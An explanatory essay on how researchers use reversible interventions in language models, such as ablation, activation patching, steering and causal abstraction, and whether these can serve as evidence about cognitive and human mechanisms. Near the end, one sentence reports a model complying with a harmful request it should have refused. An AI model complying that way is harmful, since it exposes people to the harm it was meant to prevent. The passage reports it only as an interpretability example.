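# Reversible interventions on language models as evidence about cognitive mechanisms

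## What is a reversible intervention, and what is it supposed to prove?

A reversible intervention on a language model is a change to the numbers inside the model that a researcher can undo exactly. Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next, and anyone with a copy of one can read and overwrite every number it computes to make a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their behaviour, use these interventions to find out which parts of a network affect which behaviours. Some psychologists now propose using the same experiments as evidence about cognition, including human cognition.

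Here is a simple case. A model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet", and its most likely next word is "are". A researcher runs the same words through the model again and, partway through, overwrites one activation (a number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes while processing one input) with the activation from the same place in a run on "The key to the cabinet". Now the likeliest next word is "is". On the next ordinary run "are" comes back, because the overwritten activation existed only during that one run. The weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, never changed. (If a researcher edits the weights instead, undoing the edit means putting back a saved copy.)

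Published experiments look much like this. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses two prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb ending it requires, and replaces the output of one small part of the network during one run with the stored output from the other. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single direction in the activations that carries grammatical number in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. Mirroring the activation along that direction turns singular into plural and plural into singular. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", this cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

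### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a reader needs only a few of their parts to follow these experiments. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and pieces of words if they are not. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, took apart a small open model, Pythia-70M, whose vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers (six in Pythia-70M) then adds to that vector. So each token has its own running sum, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer:

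$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

Here $r_j^{\ell}$ is the running sum for token $j$ after layer $\ell$, $O_j^{\ell}$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $m_j^{\ell}$ is what its feed-forward part adds.

Only attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then adds up information from all of them using those weights. The model predicts the verb from the running sum for "cabinet", which without attention would contain nothing about "keys". The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and contracts the result again. The entries of the longer vector are the feed-forward neurons. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's running sum with a stored vector for every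 token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate token a score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Solinsky and Pakhomov wrote down the route they expected grammatical number to take through the model before looking for it. They expected a mark of number to arise at the noun and an attention head to copy it to the last token, where it would become a signal that raises the logits of the matching verbs. Researchers can intervene anywhere along such a route, and any part they can intervene on, whether a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction in activation space, is called a component. Solinsky and Pakhomov intervened at the noun. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a short list of features, to find features that mark plurals. When they removed these features from plural subjects, the model produced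 singular verbs.

### The claim

In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a guide released as a preprint in June 2025, Lin (2025) argues for using such experiments in psychology. Lin compares them to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain area does from what a patient loses after damage to it. According to Lin, models permit manipulations that would be impossible or unethical in people, so the ability to make "precise, reversible interventions" on them "enables strong causal inferences" about how representations relate to behaviour. If the model also performs in human-like ways, Lin adds, the intervention results and the performance together can provide "converging evidence for shared computational principles".

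A revised version of *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* has since appeared in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, and its abstract still covers causal interventions and ways of relating models to human cognition. The journal's publisher also includes it among nine guides for researchers in APS Observer's *How Should Psychologists Use AI and Big Data?*, so working psychologists may well follow its advice.

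Lin's wording is careful ("can provide", not "provides"), but it runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The component claim: this component affects this behaviour in this model.
2. The mechanism claim: the model produces the behaviour by a certain cognitive mechanism.
3. The human claim: people produce it by that mechanism too.

The guide's two examples give stronger evidence about models than about people. In one, Meng and colleagues located stored facts in the feed-forward parts of a model's middle layers, and a small edit to the weights there made the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In the other, Olsson and colleagues traced a model's ability to continue a pattern such as "Cat→Gato, Dog→Perro, House→?" to particular attention heads, which detect the pattern and copy it forward. The Space Needle edit is good evidence for a component claim,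 and the work on attention heads goes some way towards supporting a mechanism claim. Neither experiment involved people, so the argument extends to them only through the clause about human-like behaviour.

### Causes and parts

Researchers intervene on a model, rather than only reading its activations, because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) gives the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. Similarly, a researcher can often train a small classifier to read grammatical number from a model's activations, but the model may still produce its verb forms by some other method.

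The philosopher James Woodward's notion of cause fits these experiments. It belongs to a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) puts it. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. The keys case fits this definition almost perfectly. X is the activation, Y is the probability of "are", and the researcher changes nothing else directly.

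Because the intervention is reversible, the same model can be compared with itself on the same input, so differences between individuals can't explain the result. Even a perfectly clean comparison supports only the component claim, that the activation affects the verb. It doesn't establish what the activation represents, and it isn't evidence about human cognition.

Woodward's definition is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that *some* intervention on X would change Y, and a large enough push on almost any activation that feeds the output will change the logits. A further test is needed to distinguish the working parts of a mechanism from everything else that could disturb it. Carl Craver proposed one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states it, the component must be a part of the system, and the two must be mutually manipulable.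 This means that intervening on the part changes what the whole does, and intervening on what the whole does changes the part. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the term "constitutive relevance" for what the test is meant to identify, which is being part of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon.

In the keys example, the swap itself is the upward half of the test. The downward half is to give the model a different agreement problem, say with a singular subject, and see whether the activation changes. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that an ideal intervention would have to manipulate the whole while leaving the part alone, which is impossible because the part belongs to the whole. In a transformer, the only way to set a different problem is to change the input, which also feeds the activation. The test is still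 a useful filter in practice, because a component that passes in both directions is a much better candidate for part of the mechanism than one that merely breaks the output when disturbed.

### From a component to a cognitive mechanism

A mechanism, in the sense Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science, is a set of organised parts and operations that together produce a behaviour. A description of a mechanism in a language model might name a particular attention head in a particular layer and the vector it copies to the last token. A cognitive mechanism is a mechanism described by the information it represents and the operations it performs on that information, whatever it is made of. A cognitive description of subject-verb agreement might say that the system registers the subject's number, keeps it available across the words in between, and chooses the matching verb form.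 Human brains don't have attention heads, so only a cognitive description could be true of both a model and a person.

One of Schiffman's smaller experiments shows that models with very different weights can perform the same computation, when that computation is described by the dynamics of their activations. Three tiny transformers, each trained from a different random start, learned to predict a process that moves among four states with fixed probabilities. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, yet their weights had almost nothing in common. Inside each model's 64-number activations, Schiffman found a three-dimensional subspace that was enough to do the task, and accuracy fell to chance without it. The dynamics within these subspaces closely matched one another and the process itself.

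The level of detail in the description matters a good deal, though. Three other networks that learned addition on a 53-hour clock face all used a kind of rotation, but with different sets of rotations. Whether they share a mechanism depends on whether "adds by rotating" is detailed enough for the question at hand.

In the keys example, suppose we have established the component claim, that replacing this activation changes "are" to "is". We would see the same change if the activation held a variable with two values, singular and plural. We would also see it if the model marked only plurals and used the singular when it found no mark, which linguists call a privative scheme. And we might see it if the activation carried something much narrower than number.

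A feature that appears to represent plurals in general may have a narrower role. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one feature that seemed to mark only plural nouns for human beings, such as "children", and another that mattered for plural verbs only when other words came between subject and verb. They also warn against testing a single pair of verbs. "Is" and "are" agree with the subject but also help form the present progressive ("is running"), so an experimenter who tests only that pair may mistake a tense feature for a number feature.

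Schiffman has evidence that the number direction represents number in general rather than a particular word. The search for the direction used only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but shifting activations along it while the models wrote freely also caused agreement errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on an LSTM, an older type of network. Researchers took sentences where the model got agreement wrong and shifted the activation towards the correct number, which improved accuracy. Repairing an error is harder to explain as mere disruption than causing one, and the paper counts such studies as preliminary evidence that models represent syntactic features.

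That still doesn't settle whether the model uses a two-valued variable or a code that marks plural and leaves singular unmarked. Solinsky and Pakhomov favour the plural mark, because the singular features they found had less effect on the verb than the plural ones. Schiffman describes a single axis with singular at one end and plural at the other. Both studied the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The two accounts may not conflict, since Schiffman's axis is late in the network, at the last token, while the plural marks start at the noun. But a successful flip can't show which code the model uses, because a plural mark would also look like a single axis, with the mark present at one end and absent at the other, and flipping it would also flip the verb.

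Schiffman measures the chance that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Keeping only the number direction left the score at 0.91 or higher in all six models, and flipping it lowered the score to 0.10 or below. Removing it lowered the score to 0.25 or below, so the models mostly chose the wrong verb. If they relied on this direction alone, removing it should have left them guessing. Something else in the activations, perhaps information about the other noun in the sentence, was favouring the wrong verb. The direction therefore affects the choice of verb but doesn't fully explain it. Schiffman makes the broader point that showing a subspace is necessary, sufficient and controllable gives "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism".

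### From the model to people

Even if swapping activations in a transformer convinced everyone that the model marks plurals at the noun and copies the mark forward to where the verb is due, it would not show how people choose the verb. English speakers also follow "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", but they could do so either in the same way or by keeping no running record of number and going back to the noun in memory once they need a verb.

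Solinsky and Pakhomov, whose experiments give a very detailed picture of agreement in a small model, think it almost certain that language models process language in a completely different way from the brain, because the architectures differ and models have no body. They hope to extract a working theory of syntax rather than an account of how people process language. Lin lists similar obstacles to drawing conclusions about people: models train on far more text than any person meets, they rely on attention and on a training procedure with no clear biological counterpart, and they have no experience of the physical world. But Lin also suggests that if two such different systems perform the same function, the model may reveal principles that hold for both. Showing this would require evidence about how people perform the function, which an intervention on a model does not provide.

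The remaining evidence that a model shares a mechanism with people is that it behaves like them. Lin's companion article, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, separates functional equivalence, which concerns outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, which concerns processes, and counts "interpreting alignment as explanation" among the fallacies. Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence for language models than for most other systems, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. Training rewards a model for continuing "the keys to the cabinet" as people do, whatever mechanism it uses. We should therefore expect its behaviour to match people's whether or not the mechanism is shared, so a match can add only a little evidence that it is.

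## How are the interventions carried out?

Every intervention has an input, a change to something inside the model, an output, and a number that measures how far the output has moved. For subject-verb agreement, the usual number is the difference between two logits, the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

Suppose LD is +3 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −2 after "The key to the cabinet". (All the agreement numbers here are hypothetical.) Then "are" is about 20 times as likely as "is" after the first phrase, because $e^3 \approx 20$, and "is" is about 7 times as likely as "are" after the second.

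### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the plural prompt, overwrites the component's activation with a replacement value, and records how far LD falls below +3. The replacement is usually one of these:

- **Zero ablation:** zeros.
- **Mean ablation:** the component's average activation over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation:** the component's activation on another input, such as "The key to the cabinet".

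Replacing an activation with zero is the crudest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If an activation normally varies between 8 and 10, zero is an extreme value that later layers never receive in ordinary use, and the output may change for that reason alone. Using an average is less extreme, but it removes everything that varies in the component, including which noun came first and what the sentence is about. Using a value from a well-chosen second input changes only what differs between the two inputs.

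In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons in six large models by replacing their values with ones from a second input. They got similar results when they used means or zeros instead. Zero ablation remains useful when there is no second input for comparison, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers.

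A researcher can also ablate one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a direction that separates one human language from another:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction, and $\mu$ is a central point such as the average activation. The expression in large brackets measures how far $h$ lies from $\mu$ along $d$, and the subtraction removes that displacement.

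One subtraction may not be enough, because information about number can lie along several directions. Millière and Buckner describe a method for this case called iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a simple classifier to read number from the activations, removes the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which look like this for agreement:

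1. Run "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activations. LD is +3.
2. Run "The key to the cabinet". LD is −2.
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the plural run. The later layers then compute as usual. LD is now +2.

The standard measure is the share of the original gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{singular}}}{LD_{\text{plural}} - LD_{\text{singular}}} = \frac{2-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.8$$

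A recovery of 0.8 means that replacing one activation moved the logit difference 80% of the way from its singular value to its plural value for this pair of prompts. It doesn't mean that the component holds 80% of the model's information about grammatical number, or that the same patch would change the verb in 80% of sentences.

A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the rest of the network accounts for only 0.2. If the activation at "keys" feeds an attention head, and the head feeds the last token, patching any one of the three might recover 0.8, because all three carry the same signal. Scores can even exceed 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components, can recover more than the full model's logit difference.

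The score also depends on whether it is calculated from logits or probabilities. If "is" and "are" were the only possible words, the probability of "are" would be 0.95 in the plural run, 0.12 in the singular run and 0.88 in the patched run. Applying the same formula to these probabilities would give a recovery of 0.91. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because using probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

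A patch can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows where it handles the language. In the agreement example, both prompts have the subject in the same place, so the patch may miss whatever the model uses to work out which noun is the subject.

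Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving on to single heads or neurons. An ordinary patch can affect everything later in the network. To test whether one component directly affects another, researchers use path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen later component.

### Is the component necessary, or sufficient?

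The patch above put a plural activation into a singular run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore "are" when the rest of the input is singular. To test whether the activation is necessary, the researcher runs the plural prompt, replaces the activation with the singular one, and checks whether the model still predicts "are". This second test is the same operation as resample ablation. Researchers call the first test denoising and the second noising.

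The two tests can disagree. Suppose removing the component that recovered 0.8 lowers LD only from +3 to +2.5. That would happen if two attention heads both copied the subject's number to the last token and either was enough. Restoring one head in the singular run brings back "are", but removing one from the plural run does little, because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR circuit.

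In an AND circuit, the behaviour depends on both heads. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, because the other still has its singular value. A researcher who runs only the removal test or only the restoration test can therefore miss working parts.

Real models contain OR-like arrangements, such as the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. These heads do little until an ablation disables another head, and then they compensate for part of the loss, about 70% of it in one study.

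Late components can also pass the sufficiency test even when the answer depends on earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the earlier steps. The removal test also detects the head and the two words.

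### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and large models have millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead, without changing anything in the model. Han and colleagues score each neuron $i$ like this:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

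The first factor is the neuron's activation on the original input minus its activation on the alternative input. The second is the gradient of the task measure $L$ (here LD), which is how much LD changes for a small change in the neuron's activation. Many neurons respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb, and their small gradients give them low scores. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring every component on a pair of prompts takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which works back from the output to calculate the gradients.

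Suppose the component we patched earlier is a single neuron, with an activation of 1.5 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one. If the gradient in the singular run is 3, the estimated effect is (1.5 − 0.5) × 3 = 3. The real patch raised LD by 4, from −2 to +2. The estimate is too low because the gradient is the slope at the starting point, and here the slope gets steeper as the activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

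In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) correct for this by adding a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For one neuron, the term is half the curvature times the square of the activation difference. With a curvature of 1.6, it adds 0.8 and brings the estimate to 3.8.

The relevant curvature is that of the network after the patch, which the neuron's own activation function predicts poorly. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse.

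Uncorrected estimates from attribution patching can be quite poor. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact patches of the connections between components, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice the true effects. The error may be concentrated in a few places, though. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of it to four components. It therefore makes sense to use attribution patching to make a shortlist, then intervene directly on what it contains. Han and colleagues did roughly this, following their attribution scores with ablations.

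### Steering

Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. To steer towards plural verbs, a researcher runs many plural and singular sentences, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{plural}} - \bar{h}_{\text{singular}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift, which equals the average difference between the two groups when $\alpha = 1$. On "The key to the cabinet", that shift might raise LD from −2 to +1. A negative $\alpha$ would push a plural prompt towards "is". If the sentences come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

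An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used one pair of prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a successor, contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token as the model generates text. Researchers can then measure how often the text shows the intended property and how particular logits change.

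A steering vector built from many examples can be reused on new prompts, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that its effect varies with context, because it depends on the activation the vector is added to and on how later layers process the sum.

Adding any large enough vector may change the output, so researchers need a control. *Steering the Language Axis* uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the language direction. If a random vector changes the output as much as the steering vector does, the language direction isn't responsible for the effect.

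### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Millière and Buckner suggest "interchange intervention" as the most neutral name for activation patching. In work on causal abstraction, researchers pair each patch with a matching change to a simple algorithm and check whether the algorithm predicts what the network does.

Suppose the algorithm has two variables, number (singular or plural) and time (present or past), and uses them to choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were". The hypothesis is that one activation in the network holds the number variable. The researcher runs two prompts:

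- "Today the keys to the cabinet", which the model continues with "are".
- "Yesterday the key to the cabinet", which it continues with "was".

The researcher runs the algorithm on the first prompt but sets the number to its value from the second. The time stays set to present, so the algorithm gives "is". The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying the activation from the second run into the first. If the model gives "is", the algorithm has predicted the result. If it gives "was", the activation carries time as well as number. This test is more demanding than an ordinary patch because neither prompt gives "is" by itself.

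The researcher repeats this with many pairs of prompts and reports how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. If they match for 92 pairs out of 100, the score is 0.92. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network to the extent that changes to its variables predict the effects of the corresponding changes to the network. A different algorithm might score just as well.

If the number variable does not correspond to any single neuron or head, researchers can use training to find a direction, or a set of directions, that makes the swaps succeed. Patching a whole activation does not involve this training.

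### What "reversible" means

As in the first keys example, a changed activation lasts only for the run in which it was changed. This is true of ablation, patching and steering, provided the researcher changes only activations. If the model wrote text while being steered, the researcher also has to remove that text and any activations stored with it before continuing the conversation. Otherwise the model will process them as part of its next input.

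An edited weight stays changed until the researcher loads the saved copy, which gives every weight exactly its old value. A model restored in this way is identical to the original and retains no trace of the experiment. (Subtracting the edit instead could leave small rounding errors.)

The best-known weight edits come from ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, the 2022 method behind the Space Needle example. Meng and colleagues began by looking for the place where GPT models store facts. They added random noise to the token vectors of a sentence's subject, which damaged the answer, and then restored saved activations to see which ones brought it back. The feed-forward parts of the early-to-middle layers stood out, at the last token of the subject. They then edited the weights there with a rank-one update, which adds a matrix made from just two vectors:

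$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, the edited layer produces $Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$. The edit therefore has a large effect only on inputs that match $v$, such as those for the Space Needle, and $u$ determines what it adds to the layer's output.

Later work weakened the evidence about where the model stores facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak largely disappeared with swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use.

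Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak. But Heimersheim and Nanda say that with slightly less noise than ROME used, the model can still find the right answer, and they report that researchers now seldom use the method. The Space Needle edit itself is unaffected, but the claim that facts are concentrated in those layers now looks less secure than it did in 2022.

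### Testing the format of a representation

Two studies from 2026 use interventions to find out how models encode structure, such as who is whose mother or which word is the subject. Rival accounts of the encoding predict different answers from the model after the same intervention, so the studies can test those accounts rather than only locate a component.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They asked about relationships the prompt implied but didn't state. Their 14 settings also included age comparisons and biological interactions. In most settings the larger models answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

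To see how the models encoded the relationships, Qin and colleagues combined internal states from two runs. The second prompt was "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". In every layer, they replaced the first prompt's activations at the first "Beth" with the second prompt's activations at "Eve". They held this combined state fixed, asked the model a question, and let it compute the answer normally.

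If the model stores a relationship as a tag on a person, Eve's activations should include "has mother Daisy". If it stores the structure of the family separately from the names, Eve should take Beth's place and have Alice as her mother. The models' answers matched the second account. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the experiment did not change the second statement. This suggests that the model has a single place for the person who is a daughter in one statement and a mother in the other.

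Qin and colleagues then tested whether an activation is roughly the sum of a name part and a role part:

$$a(\text{name}, \text{role}) \approx \phi_{\text{name}} + \phi_{\text{role}}$$

If so, subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another should cancel the name and leave only the change of role. The researchers computed this difference, then added it to one person's activations in a new prompt and subtracted it from another's. In most settings and models, the answers changed as if the two people had swapped roles.

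Another experiment tested when the models combine relationships. Qin and colleagues ran "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and moved the activations from its second statement into the run on the original prompt. If those activations encoded both links, Carol should become Alice's sister. If they encoded only the latest link, she should remain Alice's granddaughter. The answers mostly fitted "granddaughter", so the models seem to combine the links when a question arrives. In some conditions, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister", and Qin and colleagues don't know why.

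Qin and colleagues also changed what attention heads retrieve. Each token has keys, which determine whether a later token retrieves information from it, and values, which are the information retrieved. By replacing a small set of values associated with Alice, they made the models name Daisy as Beth's mother while still naming Beth as Alice's daughter. No consistent family tree fits both answers, but we should expect this result if the model uses separate sets of keys and values to look up a role from a name and a name from a role.

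The model itself answers the questions in all these experiments, so the experiments show information that the model can use. Qin and colleagues say the resulting picture, a graph of roles with names attached, is approximate.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a more explicit formula, the tensor product representation. It treats a list or sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (their positions):

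$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role has a vector $r_i$. The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table in which every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the other. The formula adds these tables, and $W$ and $b$ turn the total into a vector the same size as the network's activations. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's activations and then used it to edit them. For instance, to change the third item of a list from Z to U, they subtracted the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and added its vector for "U in third place".

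McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, and nearly all the edits worked. They then turned to seven language models, using the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence. A separately trained network reconstructed the preceding words from that one activation. They edited the activation to replace one word in lists of five, or one noun in sentences with two clauses. The reconstructions included the replacement almost as reliably as the network had reconstructed the original text. This is good evidence about how the activation encodes the words, but it doesn't show that the language model uses the encoding, because a separate network reconstructed the words.

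For a stronger test, McCoy and colleagues edited the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and let the model produce the answers itself. The tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of transforming sentences. On average across 31 types of edit, the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3% of the time.

Some edits changed a word or number. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Others changed a role. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98.0% of the time, and moving a relative clause succeeded 95.8% of the time, even though this sometimes required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

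McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the activations at the target word. This worked almost as well for changing a word but much worse for changing a role, which suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens. In another experiment, with sentences, edits that followed grammatical structure succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

These edits are a harder test than ordinary patching because the formula must compute the new activation, whereas patching copies it from a run on the desired sentence. The formula also worked for some combinations that McCoy and colleagues had left out when fitting it, such as a letter in a position where it had never appeared. A table of memorised word-and-position pairs couldn't handle new combinations. But the experimenters chose the possible roles in advance, and a richer set of roles can imitate a simpler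 one, so a good fit doesn't show exactly which roles the model uses.

Qin and colleagues combine names and roles by addition, while McCoy and colleagues multiply fillers by roles. The two findings are compatible because addition is enough when each activation holds one name and its role. Addition fails when a single activation has to hold a whole sentence, because the sum of "cats", "dogs", "subject" and "object" is the same whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. Multiplying each word by its role before adding keeps the two sentences distinct.

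## What can these experiments do that experiments with people cannot?

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to a limit on every experiment with people. A researcher can observe what one person does at one moment with a treatment or without it, but never both. If $Y_t(u)$ is person $u$'s outcome with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is the same person's outcome without it, the effect on that person is

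$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and one of the two terms is always missing. One of Holland's examples is a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We can find out how the pupil scores at the end, but not how the same pupil would have scored after a year on the standard course. van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives a medical version. A patient lives another four years after the standard treatment, and nobody learns that she would have died after one year with the new surgery.

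Psychologists often get round the problem by assigning people to conditions at random. The difference between the two groups' averages then estimates the average effect. But people differ for many reasons that have nothing to do with the treatment, so the groups have to be large for the estimate to be reliable. Even then, Holland points out, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person if effects vary a lot.

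A psychologist can test the same people in both conditions, for example to find out whether holding a list of digits in memory makes them more likely to say "the key to the cabinets are". Each person completes sentences with and without the digits. According to Holland, this works if a person's response doesn't depend on when the test happens (temporal stability) and if the earlier condition doesn't affect the response in the later one (causal transience). People often violate both assumptions, because they get tired, improve with practice, and remember the sentences. Experimenters can reverse the order for half the participants, but this cancels the carry-over only if it is equally large in both orders. They can also use new sentences the second time, but then the two conditions no longer share an input.

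### Running the same input twice

For a language model, both of Holland's assumptions hold almost by construction, because the weights stay fixed and one run doesn't affect the next. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output. A researcher can therefore run "The keys to the cabinet" with and without an ablation and subtract one result from the other. The two runs still happen one after the other, but the researcher can repeat the unchanged run afterwards to check that it gives the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

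This gives an effect for every prompt. The invented numbers below show why that matters. They give the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, before and after the researcher ablates a head that copies the grammatical number of the *nearest* noun.

| Prompt | Unchanged | Head ablated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| The key to the cabinet | 2 | 1 | −1 |
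| The keys to the cabinet | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| The key to the cabinets | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **2.75** | **0** |

The head matters for every prompt. It helps when the nearest noun agrees with the subject and hurts when it doesn't, and that pattern is a good clue to what the head does. The two effects cancel out in the average, which therefore suggests that the head does nothing.

If the four rows were four people, and the experimenter could test each of them in only one condition, with two treated and two untreated, there would be six ways to divide them. Depending on the division, the treated pair would score anywhere from 2.5 points lower than the untreated pair to 2.5 points higher. These six estimates average to the correct answer of 0, but the experimenter would get only one of them, and could not learn from any of them that the effect is −1 for two people and +1 for the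 other two.

An intervention's effect on one prompt doesn't establish its effect on others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that complied with a harmful request it should have refused. If a change to the activations makes the model refuse, that shows the change would have caused refusal on that run, but not that it would work on other requests.

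### Access, precision and exhaustive testing

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory behind interchange interventions, points out that researchers can measure and change a model's smallest variables with "perfect precision and accuracy", in contrast to those of weather, brains and economies. Trott, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, explains that psycholinguists studying people mostly have to infer mechanisms from behaviour, or at best from large-scale measures such as blood oxygen in a brain region. Neuroscientists can record single neurons in rats, but rats have no counterpart of human language that researchers can study. With a language model, researchers can read every number it computes as it produces language.

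Access to every number in a model is an enormous advantage for testing component claims, but less of one for mechanism claims, because the researcher still has to know what to test. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. Only someone who tests them with a magnet will find the difference.

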